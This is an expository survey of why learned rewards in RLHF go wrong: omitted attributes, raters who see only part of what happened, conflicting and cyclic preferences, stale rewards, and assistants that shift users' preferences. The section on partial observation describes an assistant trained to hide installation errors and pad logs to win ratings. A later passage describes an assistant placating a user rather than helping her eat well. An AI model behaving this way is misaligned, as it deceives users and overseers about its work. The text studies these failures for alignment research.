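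Two remedies are possible in this model. The first is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute where it is, if it can. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the health example, y would stay at 3 and x would stop at 3.58, which gives 99% of the best possible utility. The second is to let the principal replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible agent, which could destroy much of an omitted attribute before the first replacement. But if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, the principal can guarantee improvement by always choosing the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. Neth objects that the principal would need to measure every attribute to do this, and would then have little need for a proxy.

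### Do real proxies fit the model?

Neth agrees that optimising a proxy tends to go wrong eventually, but argues that compactness does not explain why. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. In the health example with lower bounds of 0, a model that starts at 2 on both attributes has a utility of 4, and maximising x alone raises this to 4.25. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a minimum, although a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

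As an alternative, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, the first theorem implies that an agent that settles on a state leaves the principal worse off than at the start. With a lower bound of 0, the model that starts at 3 on both attributes meets the condition, because its starting utility of 6 is higher than 4.25, the most any answer can reach with y at 0. The model that starts at 2 on both attributes does not meet it.

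Developers can reason about this condition without measuring utility by asking whether an answer that was as reassuring as possible, but did nothing to prepare the reader for worsening symptoms, would be worse than what the starting model writes. For chest pain, it surely would be. However, these results all describe the long run, and they don't show how quickly the loss occurs or whether ordinary training goes far enough to cause it.

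Neth also notes that the model is limited to proxies that omit an attribute. A proxy can instead include every attribute but weight them crudely, for example equally, because nobody knows the right weights. This does much less harm in the health example. If y matters three times as much as x, maximising the unweighted sum puts both attributes at 3.32. True utility is then 13.3, against a best possible 14.0, and neither attribute falls to its lower bound.

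That protection disappears if the weight on y is far too small. Suppose the two attributes matter equally, but the reward gives y a thousandth of the weight it gives x. The optimum then has y at about −5.6 and a true utility of −1.3, provided the lower bound allows y to go that low.

Many attributes that seem to be missing from a learned reward probably have a small weight in it rather than none. A reward model processes the whole answer, so anything in the text can affect the score. If raters sometimes considered cost, for example, it may have a small effect. The argument about omitted attributes applies more directly to facts that are not in the text, such as whether the person called an ambulance.

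### When raters see only part of what happened

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces misalignment to misspecified objectives and to differences in what people and AI systems know. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how such differences in knowledge affect preference training.

Lang and colleagues model raters who see an observation, such as a log, and form a belief about what actually happened. The raters then choose between two observations with the usual Bradley–Terry probabilities, based on how good each one looks on average under that belief. Assuming that the same events always produce the same observation, Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns how good things look to the rater, and then favours whichever policy looks best.

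Their example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. A user who sees no messages is 90% sure that the assistant left the system alone, which is worth 0, so a hidden failure looks like −0.6. If installations succeed 60% of the time, the averages are:

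| Policy | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Hide errors | 3.4 | 1.2 |

RLHF favours hiding errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows deceptive inflation when it looks better than the truly best policy would and raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

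The assistant can also clutter its output with needlessly detailed logs. Suppose a quiet success is worth 6, but a rater can't tell whether anything happened and scores it 3. A detailed log proves that the installation worked, but the clutter reduces its value to 5. RLHF favours the detailed log because the rater scores it 5 rather than 3, so the user loses a point of real value. Lang and colleagues call it *overjustification* when a policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. A health assistant might do this by explaining at length why each recommendation is safe. A rater would see how careful the answer was, but a worried reader might stop before reaching the advice to call a doctor.

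When the best-looking policy is not truly the best, the rater must overestimate it more than the truly best policy, underestimate it less, or both. For any policy, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The best-looking policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its gap is larger.

In the installation example, a hidden failure looks 4.4 points better than a visible one, so users prefer it about 98.8% of the time. With more comparisons, we could estimate this percentage more precisely, but RLHF would still favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues describe one exception, which they consider unrealistic. A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly could give correct feedback, because they would already know how often a clean log hides a failure.

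### What the choices leave undetermined

Lang and colleagues start from an earlier result about raters who see everything. If these raters choose between outcomes as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and developers know the choice probabilities for every pair, those probabilities determine each outcome's value up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

When raters see only part of what happened, their choices may not reveal which reward they have in mind, even if developers know exactly what the raters believe. Suppose raters assume that half of all readers will follow the advice in any answer. They would then expect a reward that gives 2 points when a reader follows the advice and 0 otherwise to average 1 point, the same as a flat reward of 1 point. These raters would make the same choices under either reward, but the flat one gives training no reason to favour answers that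 get people to act.

If some answers lead raters to expect that 80% of readers will follow the advice, the average is 1.6 points under the reward for following advice and still 1 under the flat reward, so raters would make different choices under the two rewards. Lang and colleagues describe in general which alternatives remain, and call these the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity disappears in some cases, and in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies.

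In small experiments, Lang and colleagues got better policies by modelling what raters believe. But the method requires an accurate model of those beliefs, and it can't resolve an ambiguity that the raters' choices leave open. The health company would learn more by contacting some of the people who asked questions and finding out what they did.

### How much would a designer have to supply?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. They measure this information in bits, as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, so a choice between two answers supplies at most one bit.

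Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the best average result that a policy can achieve with no information about its environment or about what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The *primordial value* is the best average result of an agent that knows its environment but maximises a reward containing no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot maximising such a reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They consider settings where the primordial value is close to zero and far below the contemporary value, and they call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two.

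The threshold can be anywhere in that range, including at the contemporary value, so the word can cover results only slightly worse than doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which is harmful but hardly a catastrophe. The paper therefore starts from the value of deploying no agent and measures how far an agent's performance falls from there towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. The further it falls, the more of people's achievements the agent has undone.

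The main theorem in the earlier paper gives a lower bound on the information in a reward that keeps the average result at or above the threshold V†:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here V̄ is the primordial value, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the primordial result, and Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q. A capable agent that tries to bring about a given outcome has some probability of succeeding, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest such probability for any outcome. The divergence roughly tracks the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, the designer needs to pick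 out about a million safe ones before the agent can expect to reach one of them.

If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward then needs at least 4 million bits, or 4 million comparisons at one bit each. A large company could collect that many, and the results would fit in half a megabyte.

For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up only 0.14 terabytes. But the theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a description of each one would be. With V† at 0.5, the divergence reaches a terabyte only if V̄ + σ̄/2 is zero to trillions of decimal places.

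The strongest assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Preference learning relies on generalising from one outcome to others. A rater who marks down an invented study in an answer about migraine also supplies information about invented studies in answers about other illnesses. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but they still assume that different groups are independent and leave other forms of generalisation to future work. If the outcomes in a group are all equally attainable, the factor 1/p does not shrink. The count also includes information from every source, so a reward model built on a language model starts with whatever that model learned about human preferences from its training text.

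Other assumptions limit how far the result applies to current systems. It assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward, and that which outcomes the agent can reach does not depend on which ones people want. A health assistant that a company trains with a KL penalty and then stops updating is very different from such an agent. Marklund and colleagues say that some researchers worry such frozen systems might still behave as if they were optimising an objective, and they leave open the question of when this would be safe.

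A theorem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that any misspecification, however small, allows for some catastrophic proxy. What a learned reward leaves out still matters, because the proof constructs that proxy by changing the true value function only in a tiny region around its lowest point. The paper acknowledges that such a proxy is not particularly natural, and predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned if they have to stay close enough to the true values.

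Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. In their setting, an agent with no information does little harm, so a penalty that keeps a more capable agent close to that behaviour limits the danger. Some optimisation can then be useful even when the designer supplies very little information. For any number of bits above zero, there is a proxy containing no more than that many bits, and a level of optimisation pressure, with which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem requires only the weak condition that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they do in the actual environment.

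This fits the experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which moderate optimisation helped but further optimisation did harm. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist. The improvement could be tiny, and a company's learned reward might not be a suitable proxy.

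## What happens when the judgements behind the reward conflict?

Someone asks the health assistant whether to have a screening test that catches some cancers early but causes many false alarms. One answer recommends the test and another recommends waiting. The company's raters split almost evenly because they disagree about how bad a false alarm is, so a clearer answer wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The reward model still has to give each answer a single number.

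Raters' judgements can conflict even if the raters know everything relevant. More data resolves some of these conflicts. Others leave the company with a reward that fits the judgements as well as possible but favours an answer that most raters would reject or that does more harm than good.

### Noise, cycles, disagreement and missing context

A tired rater may choose differently when shown the same pair of answers twice. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such noise, and more comparisons usually average it out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the learned reward ranks answers by their average value if the random part of a judgement is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, and a further mild condition holds.

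A single rater can also have circular preferences. Suppose a rater picks whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for clarity; and C, A, B for kindness. The rater then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the same pattern in language models used as judges, along with cycles among answers too similar for the judge to tell apart.

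Different people can also have steady but opposed preferences, as with the screening test, and one person's choice may depend on something nobody recorded. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, half of the comparisons come from raters who looked for the more helpful and honest response, and the other half from raters who looked for the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all of them doesn't receive the instruction each rater followed. This instruction is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, including who the rater was.

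An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different views. The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That would happen if every rater picked the better answer 84% of the time and made independent mistakes, or if nobody made mistakes but a fixed 16% of raters held the opposite view on every question. Showing raters the same pair twice would distinguish the two explanations. Their repeated choices would match 73% of the time if they were making mistakes, and always if they held fixed views.

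Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden context in HH-RLHF by training reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response. They then calculated how much of the total variation came from differences between the means. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method gave lower shares (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41) but also showed a drop for the combined data, so the drop is better evidence than the exact values.

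### When no score fits

Three raters who each have a perfectly consistent ranking can still produce a cycle as a group:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. A reward that agreed with these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the company compares each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. The true split is 67–33, and adding more raters in the same proportions would not improve the fit.

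Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied, a reward that gives the majority's choice the higher score in every pair exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. The example shows why a cycle rules out such a reward. Without a cycle, one answer beats all the others, so it can be given the highest score, and the same step can be repeated with the remaining answers. The theorem concerns only the order of the scores, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula would not avoid this limit.

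Liu and colleagues also ask how likely a cycle is. In their main model, the Luce model, each answer has a positive weight λ, and each rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next answer with probability proportional to its weight. With n answers and at least three raters, they show that

$$P(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result is less surprising when we count the opportunities for a cycle. If three raters rank answers completely at random, any given three answers form a cycle about 5.6% of the time. A hundred answers contain 161,700 such triples, so we should expect about 9,000 cycles, and the theorem needs only one.

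The theorem assumes that the number of raters stays fixed while the number of answers grows, and that the weights stay within fixed bounds, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better than the others. Under the Luce model, a rater places answer i above answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. A reward therefore fits the whole population perfectly, and the cycles come from sampling only a few raters from it. For a given set of answers with different weights, they disappear as the number of raters grows. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when raters and answers increase together.

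But a real population need not follow a Luce model. If a third of the public holds each ranking in the table, the cycle remains no matter how many people vote. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle. The estimate treats every division as equally likely, which is not true of real populations.

There is less evidence from actual data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the "voters" were measurements of language models, such as accuracy, running time and output length. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of six measurements produced a cycle among any three models. The result shows how easily criteria conflict, but is little evidence of how often people's judgements do. To find how often cycles occur in judgements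 of chatbot answers, researchers would need many raters to compare all three pairs among the same three answers. With only one choice per pair, they cannot even tell which answer most raters prefer.

### How a fitted reward counts votes

Preference training can also depart from the majority when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank the answers A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so a reward that puts C first would match every majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts A first.

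Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. A wins 100% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, for an average of 70%. C wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, for an average of 60%, so the reward ranks A above C.

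A may be the better compromise, since two of the five raters put C last and nobody puts A last. But A leads only because B is in the data, and every rater likes B less than A. Without B, C would beat A by three votes to two. The order of two answers on the screening test could therefore depend on which other answers the company happened to sample.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who favour C claim to prefer B to A, A's average falls to 40% and C wins. The health company's raters may not care enough to do this, but people with a commercial or political stake in the assistant's answers might.

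### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose the health company asks its users to choose between a brief answer and a fuller one. For 60% of them, the brief answer is better by 1 point because it saves time. The other 40% have a condition that only the fuller answer mentions, and for them the brief answer is worse by 10 points. If everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, the fitted reward favours the brief answer by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Yet giving everyone the brief answer instead of the fuller one has an average effect of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points.

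Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case involving a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but may leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

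The Borda count explains this too. It uses only where each person ranks an answer, so an answer that would be disastrous for someone counts no worse than one they merely like least. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method assigning each answer a single score can always recover the answers' order by average value from such choices, even with unlimited data.

Noise in people's choices can help here, because people make more mistakes when they care less. Suppose each user of the health assistant follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values. Users who gain 1 from the brief answer choose it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never do. The brief answer wins 44% of comparisons overall, so the fitted reward correctly favours the fuller one. But if we multiply everyone's stakes by five, those who gain choose the brief answer 99% of the time. It then wins 60%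 of comparisons, although its average effect is −17.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average value this loss of information can cost. They give each person a value between 0 and 1 for every answer. A number, here written γ, sets how reliably people choose what they value more. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

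$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

When γ is 1, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. When γ is 5, they choose it 99.3% of the time and the bound is 2.53, so the best answer may be worth about two and a half times as much as what training delivers.

The proof uses an example in which comparisons fail to reveal an answer that matters a great deal to a minority. When γ = 5, about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average value of 0.20, against 0.08 for any other. But the majority's many weak votes exactly cancel the minority's reliable ones, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. With one comparison per person, nothing in the data identifies the special answer.

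Standard RLHF can do much worse than this bound. According to Gölz and colleagues, its distortion is at least about γ when γ is large and there is no KL limit, and it can grow exponentially in γ with a KL limit. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

The exponential case requires the answers people compare to differ from the answers the model can give. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve an excellent answer C that the starting model almost never writes, so the model is effectively choosing between A and B. Suppose also that γ is 5, that 97% of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, and that the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2%, so B gets the higher score. Yet A's average value is 0.19 and B's is 0.03, and 71% of people would choose A over B in a direct comparison. Gölz and colleagues have not determined how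 bad RLHF can get when the compared answers come from the starting model itself.

### What optimisation does with the result

Because a weak KL penalty magnifies small gaps in score, training can make a policy almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. In the 60–40 example, a policy that starts with both answers equally likely gives the brief one 98% of the time if β is 0.1. The 40% who need the fuller answer hardly ever get it, even though the reward model has predicted the users' choices perfectly. Xiao and others call this *preference collapse*. Liu and colleagues, who cite that work, point out that developers usually stop before training converges, so the collapse in real models is partial.

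When the judgements form a cycle, the winner can depend on how many comparisons the company happened to collect for each pair. Suppose the three raters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the company collects twice as many comparisons between A and B as for either other pair. The best fit then gives A a score of 0.13, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.13. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer equally often, the trained model gives A 75% of the time, even though two of the three raters prefer C to A.

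The two instructions in HH-RLHF also show what happens when a reward combines judgements made for different purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness alone did so for 3.7%, and the one trained on both did so for 25.1%. The harmlessness model was no use by itself, since it picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts only 49.5% of the time. But nobody at Anthropic had decided that the harmful response should score higher for a quarter of these prompts. The study measured the reward models' scores and did not train chatbots on them.

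### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the policy maximise a score near the bottom of an answer's distribution of scores, rather than the average, so that a response is penalised if it does badly under some of the judgements. With the better of their two versions, the harmful response scored higher for 13.4% of the prompts, compared with 32.1% for the same model without this caution. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard combined model.

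This works well when the low scores represent harm. In other cases it lets a few people block an answer that many others need. For example, a small group of raters might give frank information about sexual health very low scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Another approach drops the single score. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method from Google DeepMind, developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. For the three-way cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, whatever the KL limit and however the developers choose the pairs.

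Nash learning preserves variety only when no answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues show that if one does, Nash learning without a KL penalty gives that answer every time, even if it wins each vote by 51% to 49%. They prove that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, but the proof again assumes a fixed number of raters who follow a Luce model. In the 60–40 example, Nash learning would always give the brief answer and lose 3.4 points on average. It avoids the contradictions of a cycle but does not recover the missing information about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another.

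Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a preference model that can represent cycles. Its length-corrected win rate on a standard chat benchmark was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for a similar method that used a Bradley–Terry reward. The ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain the gain, because with two older training methods the same preference model led to lower corrected win rates than a Bradley–Terry reward did. Their method also balances several dimensions of quality and adjusts training when one starts to dominate. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, so the results do not show whether the model served people who disagree any better.

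### Separate answers for separate groups

If the company knew which users had the condition in the 60–40 example, it could give them the fuller answer and everyone else the brief one, which would raise the average effect from −3.4 to +0.6. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop this idea for overlapping groups, where one person may belong to several groups but can receive only one answer. Their method trains a single policy that takes group membership into account. Each group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. A group also gets a distortion close to 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows.

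Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, trained policies on those comparisons, and used held-out ratings to measure how well each policy served six overlapping groups. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random. Nash learning raised average satisfaction across the population but left some groups worse off than a random choice would have.

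The method requires the developer to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to each, both in training and in use. A health company may not know who has an undiagnosed condition, and users may not want to reveal one they know about. Giving each group its own answer also works best when people disagree about what they want for themselves. It doesn't settle whether the assistant should help someone obtain a false medical certificate, because that would affect other people too.

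### Is aggregation a technical problem at all?

Someone could reply that much of this reflects a political choice rather than an error, because people disagree and every way of combining their views favours some of them. Social choice theory gives this reply some support. Liu and colleagues relate their result to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can leave every outcome open, avoid a dictator and keep the order of two options independent of a third. The Borda count fails the last condition. Even distortion rests on a contestable choice, because it takes the highest average value as its standard, and someone who cares most about the worst-off would want a different one.

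Some newer methods explicitly leave the choice to people. The method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) keeps goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness separate during training and trades them off according to weights the user specifies. It cannot determine what the weights should be or who should set them.

The political reply is right that no algorithm can discover the correct compromise on cancer screening. It is a weaker defence of current practice, because the rule often follows from a loss function and nobody chose it. Few people would defend a rule under which collecting extra comparisons between A and B makes A the winner. A legitimate decision would also need information that the comparisons lack, since they record only which answer people preferred. For example, the health company might decide, after proper consultation, that a small convenience for most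 users should never outweigh serious harm to the rest. To apply that rule, it would have to find out who is harmed and how badly.

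## Why does a learned reward go out of date?

The health company trained its reward model on comparisons that raters made, over a few months, between answers from one version of its assistant. A year later, the reward model still scores those answers the same, but the scores may have become a worse guide. Training may have led the assistant to write answers unlike any the raters compared, medical guidance may have changed, and the assistant itself may have changed what its users want.

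Each of these causes needs a different remedy, and the company can partly tell them apart by showing raters some of the original pairs again. If the raters choose as before but the reward misjudges the assistant's latest answers, the likely cause is a change in the policy. If the raters choose differently, people or the world have changed, and comparing the assistant's users with similar people who don't use it would help show whether the assistant caused the change.

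### When the policy moves

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a model change but the right output for each input stays the same. In preference training, the reward model's inputs are the policy's responses, which change as the policy is trained. This shift would do little harm if the reward model could represent the raters' preferences exactly, because enough comparisons would then teach it the right score for every response the starting model ever gives. Real reward models are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces the preferences exactly. Fitting such a model therefore involves compromises, and the fit is best where most of the data are.

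Suppose a health answer x hundred words long has a value of 4x − x², so longer answers are better up to 200 words and worse after that. The reward model can represent only straight lines. If the starting model's answers average 100 words, the best-fitting line rises by about 2 points per hundred words, and training makes the answers longer. By the time they reach 300 words, extra length lowers their value by about 2 points per hundred words, but the reward still adds 2. A million more comparisons between answers of around 100 words would only confirm the upward slope, whereas a line fitted to answers of around 300 words would slope downwards.

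Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard procedure finds the reward model parameters that minimise loss on the starting model's responses, while each training step needs those that minimise loss on the current policy's responses. The two sets of parameters normally match only at the first step, so the procedure can miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

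Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where π is the current policy and π_ref the starting model. If both responses have become three times likelier, the pair counts nine times as much. In the length example, a few of the original answers would have been close to 300 words by chance, and the refitted line would depend mostly on them.

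Ackermann and colleagues prove that with bounded weights and enough data, the weighted fit approaches the best reward model for the current policy. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so making that weight ten times as large means the same guarantee needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of answers that never appeared in the original sample.

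In their experiments, they trained a policy, refitted the reward using the weights and no new labels, and continued training, for three stages in all. A large reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training on the same number of samples. A 6.9-billion-parameter model improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points.

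The experiments support training in stages, but they are weaker evidence that the reweighting caused the improvement. At each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a comparison with one run per method, standard training won 59.6% of the time, standard training with only the penalty change won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The penalty change alone accounts for about two-thirds of the full method's gain over standard training. The researchers also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying too much, so a weight of one million becomes about 1.01.

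### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The more direct remedy is to refit the reward to raters' comparisons of the new policy's responses. Developers often repeat this cycle, called iterated RLHF, several times. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied its effects in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a small proxy reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

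In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as the policy had started each round from the original model. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but the collapse also disappeared when the researchers trained the reward on the latest round's comparisons alone, with no more data than in the first round. Comparisons of the policy's current responses therefore help even without an increase in the amount of data.

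The improvements became smaller with each round and mostly levelled off after three. After four rounds, some over-optimisation remained with every method.

A better reward also did not repair a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Mixing the old and new policies' weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. A company that finds its assistant has drifted may therefore do better to return to an earlier model than to keep training the current one, although it then gives up some of the gains further optimisation could have brought.

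Ideally, the cycle would end with a reward that stays the same when developers train against it and refit it. Wolf and colleagues explain that existing theory guarantees steady progress towards such a reward only under certain conditions, including that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy. Preference training generally violates this condition, because a weak KL penalty lets small differences in score cause large changes in the policy.

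The experiment was also easier than real retraining because the gold reward's labels were correct by definition. Human raters can only correct mistakes they notice. If they have no time to look up the invented study in a health answer, their new comparisons will reward it again. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots.

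### When people and the world move

Suppose medical guidelines stop recommending a certain painkiller for back pain. The company has 900 comparisons from before the change, in which raters preferred the answer that recommends the drug 90% of the time. It collects 100 more after the change, and raters prefer the other answer 90% of the time. In the pooled data, the outdated answer is still preferred in 82% of comparisons, so its score is about 1.5 higher. The outdated answer keeps the higher score until the new comparisons outnumber the old ones.

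Pooling old and new comparisons worked best for Wolf and colleagues because their gold reward never changed, so old comparisons were as accurate as new ones. Reweighting doesn't help either when raters' preferences change. The probability that a rater prefers one response to the other appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the full formula for the weight, and these terms cancel only if that probability has stayed the same.

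The company would do better to relabel or remove only the comparisons that depend on the old guidance than to throw away everything it collected before the revision, because thousands of the earlier judgements about clarity and tone are still sound. To find the affected comparisons, it needs a record of when each one was made and what the answers recommended. The new labels must also come from people who know about the revision. Raters without medical training may go on choosing the familiar advice, so stable choices don't prove that the reward is up to date.

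How the company should treat old data also depends on how conditions change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys a different problem, AI agents that adapt by using a record of their past interactions, but its distinction between abrupt, gradual and recurring changes is useful here. A revised guideline is an abrupt change. A gradual one might be users starting to ask about their blood test results when nearly all the comparisons concern symptoms. With recurring changes, the survey notes, old evidence can become useful again when earlier conditions return. Advice for a measles outbreak is therefore worth keeping between outbreaks, provided the company records the conditions to which it applies.

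It is hard to say how quickly these factors make preference data out of date. To measure this, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to similar groups of people at intervals of a year or more, and separate real changes in their choices from ordinary noise. An overall agreement rate would not be enough, because it would barely change if a revision reversed the right answer for one drug.

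### When the assistant changes its users

Guidelines change whether or not the company trains an assistant. The assistant's answers may change users' preferences, and training can then favour answers that change people in ways that raise ratings.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. She would end up eating badly but truly satisfied with the assistant.

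Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the reward depends on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change that state. An action may then be good by the person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones, so the developer has to choose which preferences to count.

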